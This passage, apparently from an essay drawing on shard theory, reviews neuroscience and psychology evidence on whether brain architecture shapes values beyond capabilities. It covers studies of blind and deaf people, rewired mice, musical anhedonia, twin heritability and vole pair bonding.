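Urbaniak and colleagues tested this kind of account by having 20 blind and 20 sighted people listen to nouns and verbs and change them from singular to plural. Some words were concrete, some abstract and some invented. If the visual cortex had taken on grammar, its activity should differ between nouns and verbs in all three categories. In the blind group, a program could tell concrete nouns from concrete verbs using activity in V5/MT, an area that responds to motion in sighted people. It was right 55.9% of the time, where guessing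 would give 50%, but it did not reliably beat chance for abstract or invented words. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that the area responds to how much the things and actions named by the words typically move.

This conclusion fits Makin and Krakauer's position, but the effect is small. The program did better than chance on concrete words for 14 of the 20 blind participants and 13 of the 20 sighted ones, so blindness may have made little difference. In the blind group, the program could also distinguish invented nouns from invented verbs in several other visual areas, a result Urbaniak and colleagues tentatively attribute to surprise.

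Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, take the opposite position, that a region of young cortex can develop any of a wide range of functions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reply to Makin and Krakauer more cautiously. They accept the three requirements as a reasonable definition of reorganization in the strict sense, but doubt that strengthening old inputs can explain everything the visual cortex does in blind people. For example, blind people's visual cortex responds more to sentences with complex grammar and to harder arithmetic, and those whose visual cortex is more active during grammatical tasks tend to perform better on them. These responses don't resemble an ordinary visual computation done through another sense.

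A reader has to tell mirror-image letters such as "b" and "d" apart, although a cup is still a cup when reversed. In sighted readers, the region for printed words helps make this distinction. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* found that in blind Braille readers it depends on other regions, including parts of the parietal cortex. The paper suggests that these regions were already suited to geometry and that reading Braille uses this ability for a new purpose.

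Scans of infants complicate both positions. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 475 infants, about two weeks old, with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. It measured how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together at rest. In sighted adults, activity in visual cortex tracks activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement more closely than activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in language, planning and other complex thinking. In blind adults, it tracks prefrontal activity more closely.

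Outside the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the infants' visual areas were more like those of blind adults than those of sighted adults. The primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups. Blind people may therefore keep part of a pattern that everyone starts with and that sight normally changes. This favors Makin and Krakauer's view that the relevant connections exist from the beginning. But the blind adults had specialized links that Tian and colleagues did not find in infants, such as a closer link between the visual and prefrontal areas that respond to language. Some of the organization probably develops through experience, although the same areas may just be harder to locate in an infant's brain.

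The dispute affects how strong the evidence from these cases is. If Makin and Krakauer are right, a capability moves only to tissue that could already support it, and the architectures being compared are more alike than they seem. But if cortex that evolved for vision can learn to process grammar, as Saccone and colleagues argue, blind people would be a more demanding test. The latter view also fits better with shard theory's assumption that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out close to random. On either view, the evidence is about perception, language and concepts, and doesn't show whether moving a capability changes what a person wants.

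### Growing up without part of the cortex

A stroke around the time of birth can destroy much of the left hemisphere, which handles most language processing in most adults. Bedny (2024) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Neuroplasticity* that people with extensive damage of this kind show little or no change in their language as adults, and that they process language in areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left. Similar damage in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand language.

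Makin and Krakauer are less optimistic. They point out that most babies who have such strokes develop lifelong disabilities, and that some studies have found language problems whichever hemisphere was damaged. They agree that some children develop normal language, but they don't think the right hemisphere has to learn a new function for this to happen. It already contributes to language in most people, and in a few it handles most language processing even without an injury.

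Makin and Krakauer reproduce brain scans of a person born without a left temporal lobe. In this person, sentences activate temporal and frontal areas only in the right hemisphere. In a typical person, the same areas on the right are also active, though less so than those on the left. The person with the missing lobe therefore seems to process sentences entirely with tissue that would have helped process them anyway.

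Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Children who lose the left hemisphere can come to process language with the right, as they can after an early stroke. People with only one hemisphere can also learn to recognize words and faces, whichever hemisphere remains, though less accurately than other people.

Pope relied on such cases when he said that people who have lived with one hemisphere since shortly after birth differ little from others in values or behavior. The recovery of language makes this claim more plausible but doesn't establish it. The operation usually weakens one side of the body and removes half of the visual field, which changes behavior in some ways, but these are differences in capability. Tests of vocabulary or face recognition don't measure values, so they can't show whether someone is less ambitious or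 fonder of company than a sibling.

A better comparison would be between people who kept only the left hemisphere and people who kept only the right. Unlike healthy volunteers, both groups would have had epilepsy and major surgery. If researchers also matched the groups for abilities, responses to reward and age at the operation, a lasting difference in how much they cared about friends, music or money would suggest that the hemisphere itself mattered.

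Blind people offer a milder version of this test. *Stable individual plasticity patterns in blindness* followed eight people, all blind from birth, for two years and found that the connections of each person's visual cortex were distinctive enough to identify that person from one scan to the next. Researchers could test whether these stable differences predict people's choices after accounting for what each person can do, although they would need far more than eight participants.

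### How little of the architecture has changed

All these cases show that different tissue can support similar abilities, and often similar concepts, as one would expect if capabilities screen off architecture from concepts. But the tissue is nearly always cortex. The ferret researchers thought auditory cortex could process signals from the eye because the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. These areas share a basic circuit, in which signals from the thalamus arrive in a middle layer, local connections amplify them, and other connections inhibit neighboring cells. As far as anyone knows, they also learn in similar ways. Makin and Krakauer consider it an open question whether the surgery would have worked if the signals had gone to prefrontal cortex, which lacks some of these features.

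Moving a function from one area of cortex to another is thus more like running the same kind of network on different input than like replacing a transformer with a convolutional network. Recovery can be much worse when the damaged tissue is of another type. Bedny mentions memory as an exception to the rule that children recover well. Early damage to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, can leave lasting problems that the rest of the brain doesn't make up for.

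The circuits below the cortex that respond to food, pain and other rewards or punishments are also mostly intact in people who are blind or missing part of the cortex. This partly helps the comparison, because it keeps the reinforcement signals roughly the same. But it also means blind and sighted people may come to value the same things largely because the same reward circuits shaped their learning. These cases provide little evidence about architectures in which sights, sounds and thoughts reach those circuits by different routes.

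### A shorter route to fear

An experiment on mice did change such a route. Mice learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock faster than they learn to fear a light. This may be because the auditory relay in the thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, a structure below the cortex that is essential for learned fear, while visual signals mostly take indirect routes. Ellsworth's doctoral thesis from Sur's laboratory, *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity* (2004), tested whether mice would learn to fear a light faster if visual signals took the auditory route. Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues published the result in *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway*.

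Ellsworth and her collaborators operated on ten one-day-old mice, destroying a structure that supplies the auditory relay. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the relay, as they had in the ferrets. Ten other mice went through the same procedure without the damage. As adults, the mice received three mild foot shocks in one session, each at the end of a five-second cue. The cue was a flickering light for some mice and a noise for others. Two days later, the researchers presented the cue in a different box and measured how long each mouse froze, which is how mice respond to danger.

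After one session, the rewired mice froze when they saw the light, but the normal mice did not. Both groups froze at the noise. After three sessions, the normal mice had also learned to fear the light, and the groups no longer reliably differed. After one session, the light also raised a marker of brain activity in the auditory relay and the amygdala of the rewired mice, but not in those of the normal mice. Sur concluded in MIT News' *Adult brain shows more plasticity than previously believed* that the amygdala has no built-in barrier to learning about sights that reach it by the right route.

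This experiment comes closer than the others to testing values, and it poses a problem for the strict form of Randall's claim. Both groups of mice could see the light, since both initially attended to it when it came on. They received the same shocks and presumably found them equally painful. Yet after one session, knowing how a mouse's brain was wired helped predict whether it would fear the light.

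Counting faster learning about lights as an extra capability would defend the claim only by making it true by definition. A better reply is that the effect was temporary, since the normal mice developed the same fear with more experience. The wiring may therefore affect how soon an animal acquires a value more than which values it ends up with.

That reply depends on the animal getting more experience. A wild mouse may meet a particular danger only once, and a mouse that has learned to avoid a place has no further chance to find out that it is safe. Shard theory itself holds that the order of experiences matters, so a fear that forms a few days earlier could change which other values form by changing which experiences come next.

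The surgery also destroyed part of the hearing pathway, and mice that hear less well might pay more attention to lights. The rewired mice still learned to fear the noise, but that doesn't show that they heard it normally. As a control, the researchers damaged a different structure in five mice, which increased visual input to another part of the thalamus that connects to the amygdala. These mice did not learn faster than normal ones, which suggests that the auditory relay was responsible, though five mice is a small sample. Freezing is a reflex-like response to a threat, and the experiment didn't test whether the mice would give up food or shelter to avoid the light.

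## What blind and deaf people prefer

Researchers have asked blind and deaf people about preferences that nobody could infer from a mouse's freezing, such as what they look for in a partner or whether they hope for a deaf or a hearing child. The answers concern values, unlike most of the earlier evidence, which was about sorting animals or predicting where Sally will look. However, people can more easily say that something matters to them than give something up for it.

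### Judging a figure by touch

Many studies, mostly of Western men, have found that men prefer women with a waist-to-hip ratio of about 0.7. Men might learn this preference from pictures of models and actresses. Johan Karremans, Willem Frankenhuis and Sander Arons tested that idea in the Netherlands with men blind from birth, who have never seen such pictures. *The Anatomy Of Desire* (Bergner, 2010) describes how Arons took two headless, identically dressed mannequins to the men's homes. One had a ratio of 0.7 and the other 0.84, which is close to the average woman's. The men felt the waist and hips of each mannequin and scored its attractiveness.

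Nineteen blind men took part. Nineteen sighted men looked at the mannequins, and another 19 felt them while blindfolded. Dolan (2010), in *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio*, gives the approximate average scores on a ten-point scale:

| Group | Ratio of 0.7 | Ratio of 0.84 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind men, by touch | 7 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Sighted men, by sight | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
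| Sighted men, blindfolded | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

Most men in every group preferred the narrower waist, though Karremans had expected the blind men to differ. According to the study's abstract (reproduced in Lewis 2009, *Eye of the Beholder*), the preference was stronger in sighted men, so visual experience might reinforce it.

The blindfolded men make that last inference doubtful. They had a lifetime of visual experience, but their preference was, if anything, slightly weaker than the blind men's. Only the men who looked at the mannequins had a clearly stronger preference, perhaps because it is easier to compare two figures by eye than by hand. The difference may therefore reflect how they examined the mannequins rather than a stronger lasting preference. This is a guess based only on rounded averages from groups of 19 men.

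### Three ways to acquire the same taste

One explanation Karremans and colleagues considered for the blind men's preference is that men inherit it, because women with low waist-to-hip ratios were healthier or more fertile in the past. If men inherit a tendency to find certain shapes or smells rewarding, that is a reinforcement signal, which Randall's claim holds constant. But if they inherit a leaning toward this shape that involves no reward, architecture is directly affecting a value. The experiment could not reveal such an effect, because blind and sighted men would presumably inherit the same leaning.

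Another possibility is that blind men learn the preference from what people say. Karremans doubted this because both mannequins had a waist narrower than their hips, so hearing that hourglass figures are attractive wouldn't be enough to choose between them. The men would need to have learned that a more pronounced hourglass is better. But blind people are good at working out things they haven't been told. A man who knows that women usually have narrower waists than men could infer that the curvier mannequin is more feminine, much as someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers. Karremans and colleagues themselves suggest something similar.

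Evidence from Peru also favors a cultural explanation. Bergner describes research on the Matsigenka, in which men living in a park closed to almost all outsiders did not prefer low ratios. Matsigenka men outside the park, within reach of Western media, had tastes closer to those of Western men, and men in a nearby mixed population with still more Western contact had the same tastes as Western men. If culture is responsible, the Dutch result means that a preference can reach blind men through conversation and sighted men partly through pictures. The screening-off claim predicts this, provided that both routes carry the same information.

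Bergner also mentions a theory that men might be born liking scents that tend to accompany a low ratio, and gradually come to like the shape as well. A sighted man would connect the scent with the shape by sight, and a blind man by touch. The baby in Pope and Turner's example becomes attached to juice in much the same way. This explanation would support the claim best, since two senses would be supplying the same knowledge of shape and producing the same value. But the mannequins had no scent, and the experiment did not test where the men's preferences came from. All three explanations predict that blind and sighted men will agree.

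### How much a partner's looks matter

A man can prefer one figure to another without caring much about figures. In *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*, Scheller, Matorres and colleagues (2021) surveyed 38 blind and 56 sighted adults online about what matters to them in a partner. Each group had equal numbers of men and women. Participants rated the importance of 33 features from 1 to 7. The features were grouped into physical attractiveness, status and resources, and personality and values.

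Blind men cared much less about physical attractiveness than sighted men did. The published test statistic implies a gap of about

4.83 × √(1/19 + 1/28) ≈ 1.4 standard deviations,

which is very large for a psychological survey. Among women, the blind and sighted averages were almost the same. The effect of sight therefore depended on sex, and this interaction had a partial eta squared of 0.09, meaning that it accounted for 9% of the variation left over once the other effects in the analysis were removed.

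The survey detected no difference between blind and sighted people in how important they rated status or personality. Women rated both higher than men did (partial eta squared was 0.075 for status and 0.065 for personality). A survey of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between blind and sighted people, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

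The measure of physical attractiveness is flawed because, besides a firm body and healthy hair, it included not being physically disabled and not having a lisp or stutter. Blind men may be more tolerant of disability because they are disabled themselves, which would lower their scores even if they cared about beauty as much as sighted men do. But Scheller and colleagues also analyzed a single question about good looks and found the same pattern. Blind men rated good looks as less important than sighted men did, and the ratings of blind and sighted women did not differ.

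The blind women's answers are harder to explain, since blind women can't see a partner's looks any more than blind men can. Scheller and colleagues think the reason may be social. They asked whether a partner's appearance affects how other people see the participant. Fifteen of the 19 blind women said yes, as did 75% of sighted women and 86% of sighted men, but only 8 of the 19 blind men did. Across the sample, people who said yes also cared more about a partner's looks.

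On this account, a woman who has never seen a face can value a handsome partner because her sighted friends will notice him. Predicting that preference would require information about the people around her as well as her own capabilities. The preference might also cause the belief, since someone who already cares about looks may be quicker to assume that others do. And blind women may mean something different by attractiveness. Scheller and colleagues cite a study in which ratings of men's faces depended heavily on how dominant and trustworthy the men looked, qualities a person can judge without sight.

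### Blind from birth or later

Earlier studies agree with this one about looks but not about status. Scheller and colleagues report that Hasenkamp and colleagues (2005) found that men blind from birth cared less about attractiveness than sighted men did, and that blind people of both sexes cared less about status and resources. Hasenkamp and colleagues concluded that people adjust what they demand in a partner to what they think they can offer. If that is right, part of the difference comes from how sighted people treat blind people, and would exist even if blind people had no trouble judging beauty.

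Pinquart and Pfeiffer (2012) found that visually impaired teenagers valued looks and possessions less, and emotional maturity more, than sighted teenagers did. Looks mattered least to those who were totally blind. This is good evidence that sight itself affects how much they value looks, because teenagers with some remaining vision also face prejudice about their disability. But the prejudice may be worse for those who can't see at all.

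The studies also differ in when participants lost their sight. All of Hasenkamp's blind participants were blind from birth. About half of Scheller's were too, but the rest lost their sight later, at ages up to 60. Scheller and colleagues combined the early-blind and late-blind participants because none could now see a partner, and also analyzed the two groups separately as a check.

This difference matters for the screening-off claim because the relevant capabilities are the ones people had while their values were forming. If a man who went blind at fifty now cares as little about looks as a man blind from birth, his preference has probably changed since he lost his sight. If he still cares a great deal, his history predicts his values better than his current abilities do. A sample of nineteen blind men is too small to show which of these is true.

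### Voice, smell and touch

Blind people might make up for what they can't see by caring more about everything else they can perceive in a partner. *A Compensatory Effect on Mate Selection?* (Sorokowska, Oleszkiewicz and Sorokowski, 2018) tested this with 78 blind and 41 sighted people in Poland. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether a potential partner's voice, skin or smell "can make a big difference to me."

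The clearest effect in the Polish study was on how men rated voice. Blind men gave it 4.50 on average and sighted men 3.58. Women rated it highly whether they were blind (4.53) or sighted (4.27). Neither smell nor touch mattered reliably more to blind people, though both groups already rated smell above 4, which left little room for an increase. Scheller and colleagues likewise found that blind people cared more about a pleasant voice, but not about a pleasant smell. Touch may matter less early on because touching a stranger is too intimate. Blind people told Scheller and colleagues that they don't feel a potential partner's face or body until they are close.

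*A Compensatory Effect on Mate Selection?* also asked participants about strangers of their own sex. Blind people again gave voice more weight than sighted people did (4.01 against 3.46), which makes a specifically romantic taste for voices less likely. A voice carries information about someone's age, health and character, and a person who can't get that information from a face has more reason to listen. Blind and sighted men may want the same qualities in a partner but judge them by different evidence, in which case blindness changes the evidence people rely on more than it changes their values.

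Sorokowska and colleagues warn that people may not choose the kind of partner they say they prefer. They questioned participants only once, so they could not check whether the answers were stable. More convincing evidence would come from studying real couples, or whom blind men and women agree to meet again after a first conversation.

### Feeling blue without seeing red

Color raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. About 8% of men of European descent have red-green color blindness, which makes it hard to tell, for example, red from brown or pink from gray. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such men connect colors with the same emotions as other men do. The participants were 64 color-blind men and 66 other men in Switzerland, mostly students and university staff. About half of each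 group saw the names of 12 colors, and the rest saw patches of those colors. For each color, participants chose any number of 20 emotions, or none, and rated how intense each was.

The answers of color-blind men and men with ordinary color vision correlated at 0.82 for color names and 0.80 for patches, and men with severe color blindness did not answer differently from men with mild color blindness. How the men saw the colors seems to have had only a small effect on their answers. The men with ordinary color vision were more consistent between names and patches than the color-blind men.

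These results concern what people know more than what they value. A man can report that red goes with anger because he has heard it all his life, and still feel nothing when he looks at red. Showing him a patch of color doesn't solve this, since he may recognize it as red from its brightness and then report what he knows about red. Associating a color with a pleasant emotion also doesn't show that he would choose it, since someone may agree that yellow is joyful and never buy anything yellow.

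A stronger test would let men choose between shirts or wall paints that differ only in color, with a small price on the one they prefer. A color-blind man and a man with ordinary vision could give identical answers about red and still pay different amounts for it. Jonauskaite and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two groups differed in their color preferences, so their choices may well differ even where their answers match.

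### Hoping for a deaf child

A deaf person can also have preferences about deafness itself. Many people who sign see themselves as members of a community with its own language, history and customs, and write "Deaf" with a capital letter to mark this. *Deaf Community and Genetics* (Emery, Palmer and Boudreault, 2013) reports that members of this community typically don't want a treatment or cure. Genetic tests for deafness gave researchers a way to study how far this attitude extends.

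Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (1998), in *Attitudes of Deaf Adults toward Genetic Testing for Hereditary Deafness*, surveyed 87 deaf people at a British conference on Deaf culture. 55% thought genetic testing would do more harm than good, compared with 21% of the American public in an earlier survey about genetic screening. Thirteen (15%) said they would prefer to have deaf children. Nature's *Deaf by design* (2004) reports the objection that the survey was small and had reached mainly Deaf activists.

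Middleton's group therefore ran a larger survey, with 1,314 people from all over Britain. Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (2001), in *Prenatal Diagnosis for Inherited Deafness*, asked whether they would consider a test for deafness during pregnancy:

| | Deaf | Hard of hearing or deafened later | Hearing, with a deaf parent or child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 644 | 143 | 527 |
| Would consider the test | 21% | 39% | 49% |
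| Of these, prefer hearing children | 36% | 61% | 69% |
| Of these, would consider ending the pregnancy if the child were deaf | 6% | 11% | 16% |

Among the 132 deaf people who would consider the test, 56% had no preference and 8% preferred deaf children. Three said they would consider ending a pregnancy if the child could hear. In every group, most of those who wanted the test wanted it to prepare for the child.

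The same answer may also reflect different values. A Deaf couple may want a deaf child so that their language and culture will continue. Middleton and colleagues suggest that others worry about teaching a hearing child to speak, or want a deaf sibling for a child they already have. They also warn that people might act differently in an actual pregnancy. The sample was self-selected, and only 14% of people who received the questionnaire through magazines returned it.

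### Hearing or belonging

The differences in attitude shown in the table could come from community as easily as from degree of hearing, because deaf people are also more likely than hard-of-hearing people to sign and to have Deaf friends. The 2001 survey partly separated the two by classing participants with hearing loss as culturally Deaf if British Sign Language was their first language and they associated with the Deaf community. Culturally Deaf participants were more likely than others with hearing loss to refuse the test, and 9 of the 11 deaf people who wanted the test and preferred deaf children were culturally Deaf. In the conference survey, too, culturally Deaf people had much more negative views of genetic testing than the others, half of whom were unsure whether it did more harm than good.

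Neither survey matched the two groups for how much they could hear, and culturally Deaf people may hear less on average. Cochlear implants offer a better comparison because they can change a deaf person's hearing without removing the person from a community. *Impact of Genetic Counseling and Connexin-26 and Connexin-30 Testing on Deaf Identity* describes two studies in which implant users identified more with hearing people than non-users did. In one, however, users and non-users held similar beliefs about deafness and Deaf culture. In the other, about as many users as non-users identified with both the Deaf and hearing communities. Better hearing apparently affected people's identity more than their views of deafness.

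Hearing people with deaf relatives provide a reverse test, because they can hear but share with deaf people the experience of living with deafness. Freeman, Bristowe and colleagues (2023), in *Should genes for non-syndromic hearing loss be included*, interviewed 14 deaf people and 13 hearing parents of deaf children in Australia. Most participants did not consider deafness a disability. None thought it severe enough to include in genetic screening for prospective parents, though some thought screening could help parents prepare. An earlier review by Freeman's team found that hearing people who grew up with deaf parents don't necessarily see deafness as unfortunate either.

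Freeman and colleagues recruited partly through deaf organizations, and 25 of the 27 participants had at least a graduate certificate, so other parents may think differently. In the British survey, most hearing relatives who wanted the test preferred to have hearing children, so having a deaf relative evidently does not guarantee a positive view of deafness.

Views also differ between societies. In *Predictors of premarital screening and genetic counseling knowledge and attitude*, the vast majority of deaf and hard-of-hearing women surveyed in Tabuk, Saudi Arabia, supported mandatory genetic screening before marriage and considered it essential if either partner had hereditary deafness. This doesn't directly contradict the British results, because screening a couple before marriage is different from testing a pregnancy. But it would be surprising if being deaf were enough to make someone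 oppose genetic testing. Hearing may still have some influence, since the type of disability helped predict the women's attitudes, as did their age, education and place of residence.

A person who loses hearing in middle age often has neither a Deaf upbringing nor easy access to the Deaf community. The Limping Chicken (2024), a British deaf news site, published an essay by a writer who had suddenly gone deaf at 47. Eight years later, the writer was still grieving and had found most signers unwelcoming to someone who signed slowly. The writer did not oppose gene therapy for deafness. One essay can't show how common such experiences are, but it illustrates why a hearing test alone would be a poor guide to what a deaf person wants.

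The question became practical in 2026, when American regulators approved Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for a form of deafness. It treats a rare type affecting about 50 newborns a year in the United States. The National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) opposes using gene therapy to change whether people can hear. After the approval, a panel at Gallaudet University, which teaches mainly in sign language, acknowledged that some deaf people and families may welcome the treatment. An advocacy group's position may not reflect what its members prefer, and surveys that ask deaf people about an available treatment would be more informative than the older ones about hypothetical tests.

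On present evidence, attitudes to deafness are more closely related to community and upbringing than to hearing. This is compatible with Randall's full claim, which also takes account of the surrounding world, but capability predicts little by itself. It is uncertain whether community shapes these attitudes, because people who already feel positive about deafness may be more likely to join a Deaf community. Belonging also depends partly on a capability, since fluent signing was one of the conditions for counting as culturally Deaf, and early access to a sign language makes fluency more likely. Studying hearing people who grew up signing with deaf parents could help separate the effects of fluency from those of deafness, especially if researchers compared them with hearing people who learned to sign for work.

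None of these comparisons isolates the effect of architecture. The most common causes of blindness in Scheller and colleagues' sample were diseases of the eye or optic nerve, and the conference survey did not record why people were deaf. Blind and deaf people also have human reward circuits, so the studies provide little evidence about agents that differ in what they find rewarding. A larger survey could test Randall's prediction about deafness by recording why each person is deaf, along with their level of hearing, age at onset, language and community.

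## Same abilities, different rewards: music, voles and inherited values

Some people perceive melody and rhythm normally and enjoy food, sex and money, but get little or no pleasure from music. Psychologists call this specific musical anhedonia. It is close to the reverse of blindness and deafness, in which a capability differs while the reward circuits stay much the same.

### Hearing music without enjoying it

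Researchers usually test for the condition with the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire, which asks how much people seek out music, use it to change their mood, respond to it emotionally, like moving to it and enjoy sharing it with others. *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, an account of recent research from UBneuro, the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute, reports that about 10% of people score very low. McGill University, whose researchers worked on some of the same studies, says 3–5% of people have the condition itself. Scores vary continuously, so any such figure depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

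A low score could also come from depression or from trouble perceiving music. Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, therefore identified healthy people who perceived music normally and had neither depression nor a general lack of pleasure. These people gave pleasant music low ratings and showed no autonomic (involuntary) response to it, such as a faster heartbeat or sweatier skin. But their behavior and bodily responses were normal when they won money. The bodily measurements matter because people who think of themselves as unmusical might give low ratings out of habit, but they can't easily control how much they sweat.

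Martínez-Molina and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, used brain scans to look for the cause. They used the questionnaire to form three groups of 15 people, with low, average and high sensitivity to music. In the scanner, participants rated their pleasure moment by moment as they listened to musical excerpts, and played a gambling game for money. In the low group, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a subcortical structure central to reward, but gambling produced a normal amount. Activity in the right auditory cortex and in the reward region around the accumbens also rose and fell together less closely in the low group, and more closely than average in the high group.

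Martínez-Molina and colleagues suggest that in people who don't enjoy music, the auditory cortex processes music normally but has a weak influence on the reward circuit. The scans can't show whether the weak influence or the lack of enjoyment came first. These people probably listen to less music, and years of listening might strengthen that influence.

A single case suggests that the problem may sometimes extend beyond music to sounds of any kind. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a person called BW, who perceived music normally but had unusual wiring between auditory and reward regions. BW scored almost six standard deviations below the average on the music questionnaire. On a general questionnaire about physical pleasures, BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure on 91% of the questions about sound and 22% of the others, compared with 20% and 17% for the comparison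 group.

Other people with musical anhedonia still enjoy the urge to move to music. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* tested their response to groove, the quality that makes people want to tap or dance. Earlier brain scans had linked the accumbens to the pleasure of such music and motor regions to the urge to move. If music can activate the brain's reward system by more than one route, a person might lose the pleasure of a slow song but still enjoy dancing.

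Mas-Herrero and Josep Marco-Pallarés generalized from this work in a review they led in 2025. According to UBneuro, they argue that reward sensitivity isn't a single trait, and that enjoying any particular thing depends on how well the brain systems that process it communicate with the reward circuit. They think similar disconnections might explain why some healthy people get unusually little or unusually great pleasure from food, company or art. So far, the evidence is much better for music than for the other three.

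### Which signal has to be the same?

Musical anhedonia is strong evidence that capabilities alone don't screen off architecture from values. If they did, people who perceive music equally well and have had similar experiences should enjoy it about equally. Musical anhedonia doesn't count against Randall's version of the claim, which also holds reinforcement signals fixed, because people with the condition don't get the signal that music gives others.

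But the case shows that "the same signals" has to be defined in detail. These people's reward circuits work well when they win money, so matching people on general sensitivity to reward would miss the difference. A researcher would have to match people on how strongly each kind of experience activates the circuit.

For sugar this is fairly simple, since the tongue detects it and an inherited circuit responds. A melody is harder, because the listener first has to learn what kinds of music to expect. If the pleasure depends on a connection that carries this learned information from the auditory cortex to the accumbens, that connection could be counted as part of the reward signal or as part of the brain's general wiring. The rewired mice that learned to fear a light sooner raised a similar problem, since the surgery changed only the route that visual signals took to the amygdala.

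### Inheriting a love of music

Twin studies can estimate how much of the variation in musical pleasure is associated with ability and how much with reward. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other in some trait more than fraternal twins do, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra resemblance comes from genes. Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences.

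Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, gave the Barcelona questionnaire to 9,169 Swedish twins, aged 51 on average. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins, which led to an estimated heritability of 54%. Many of the twins had also taken a test of how well they could distinguish melodies, pitches and rhythms, and most had answered questions about how strongly they respond to rewards in general. The researchers used these measures to divide up the differences in how much people enjoy music:

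| Source of the differences | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Genetic influences shared with music perception | 6% |
| Genetic influences shared with general sensitivity to reward | 10% |
| Genetic influences shared with neither | 38% |
| Everything else, including measurement error | 46% |

So even among people with the same scores for perception and general reward, genes would still help predict who enjoys music more. This could be because people inherit differences in how strongly music activates the reward circuit, or because genes affect musical taste in a way that involves neither ability nor reward. The twin data can't distinguish these possibilities.

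The 38% is also probably too high. Participants took the perception test about ten years before they answered the questionnaire, and a short test measures ability imperfectly, so the 38% would include any genetic influence that works through abilities the test missed. It would also include genetic influences that work through surroundings, for example if a child who enjoys singing slightly more than others asks for lessons and makes musical friends. Shard theory would predict that this small initial difference grows, since each enjoyable lesson is another reinforcement event.

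Estimates based on people's measured DNA are lower. For *Genetic underpinnings of chills from art and music*, Bignardi, Admiraal and colleagues (2026) asked Dutch adults whether they sometimes feel chills when they hear a melody they like, and analyzed answers from 15,606 people with DNA data. Family relatedness accounted for 29% of the differences in their answers, but common DNA variants accounted for only 7%. The gap may come from rare variants, genes that act in combination, or surroundings that relatives share. The genetic influences on chills from music overlapped only partly with those on chills from poetry and visual art (correlation 0.58), which fits the idea that different pleasures reach the reward circuit by partly separate routes.

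Family surroundings may matter more for some musical values than for others. *Dimensions of music use motivations* estimated heritabilities of 38–52% for people's reasons for using music. The estimate was lowest for social reasons, and for these a model with shared surroundings and no genetic influence fit slightly better than one with genetic influence and no shared surroundings.

### Changing what a vole finds rewarding

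Researchers can't ethically alter a person's reward circuits to see what that person comes to love, but they have done something similar with voles, small rodents that resemble mice. Prairie voles form pair bonds. According to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, a bonded vole stays close to its mate, attacks strangers and becomes distressed when the two are separated. In the usual laboratory test, the animal chooses between spending time with its partner and with a stranger, so the test measures a preference, which most of the evidence from blind and deaf people does not.

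Closely related species don't bond in this way. One difference is where their brains have the receptors that let cells respond to oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more of these receptors than montane voles do in reward regions such as the nucleus accumbens. In montane voles, which mate with many partners, the receptors are more concentrated in regions that control innate sexual behavior.

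Experiments suggested that this difference mattered. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, reports that female prairie voles came to prefer a particular male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, and that a receptor-blocking drug prevented this. Vasopressin, a similar hormone, seems to do more in males. Blocking one of its receptors before mating can stop a male from forming a preference for his partner or from attacking strangers.

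In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues tried to create such a preference in male meadow voles, another species that doesn't normally bond. They used a virus to carry the prairie vole's gene for a vasopressin receptor into the ventral pallidum, a reward region of the brain. Males that received the gene there became much more likely to prefer a female they had lived with to a stranger.

Adding one gene changed what these animals chose, apparently without giving them any new ability. However, *BAC-Based Sequencing of Behaviorally-Relevant Genes in the Prairie Vole* lists social recognition among the behaviors that vasopressin and its receptors regulate, so the treated males might also have become better at telling one female from another. A separate test of recognition could rule that out. The experiment also doesn't show that one gene is enough to produce monogamy, because the meadow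 vole's brain already had the rest of the circuit, and preferring a familiar female in a test is only one part of a pair bond.

### Bonding without the oxytocin receptor

A 2023 study complicated this account. Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles that had no working oxytocin receptors. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that both males and females still bonded, although the earlier drug experiments had suggested that they needed the receptor to do so. However, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* adds that their preference for a partner developed later than usual and that they were friendlier to strangers.

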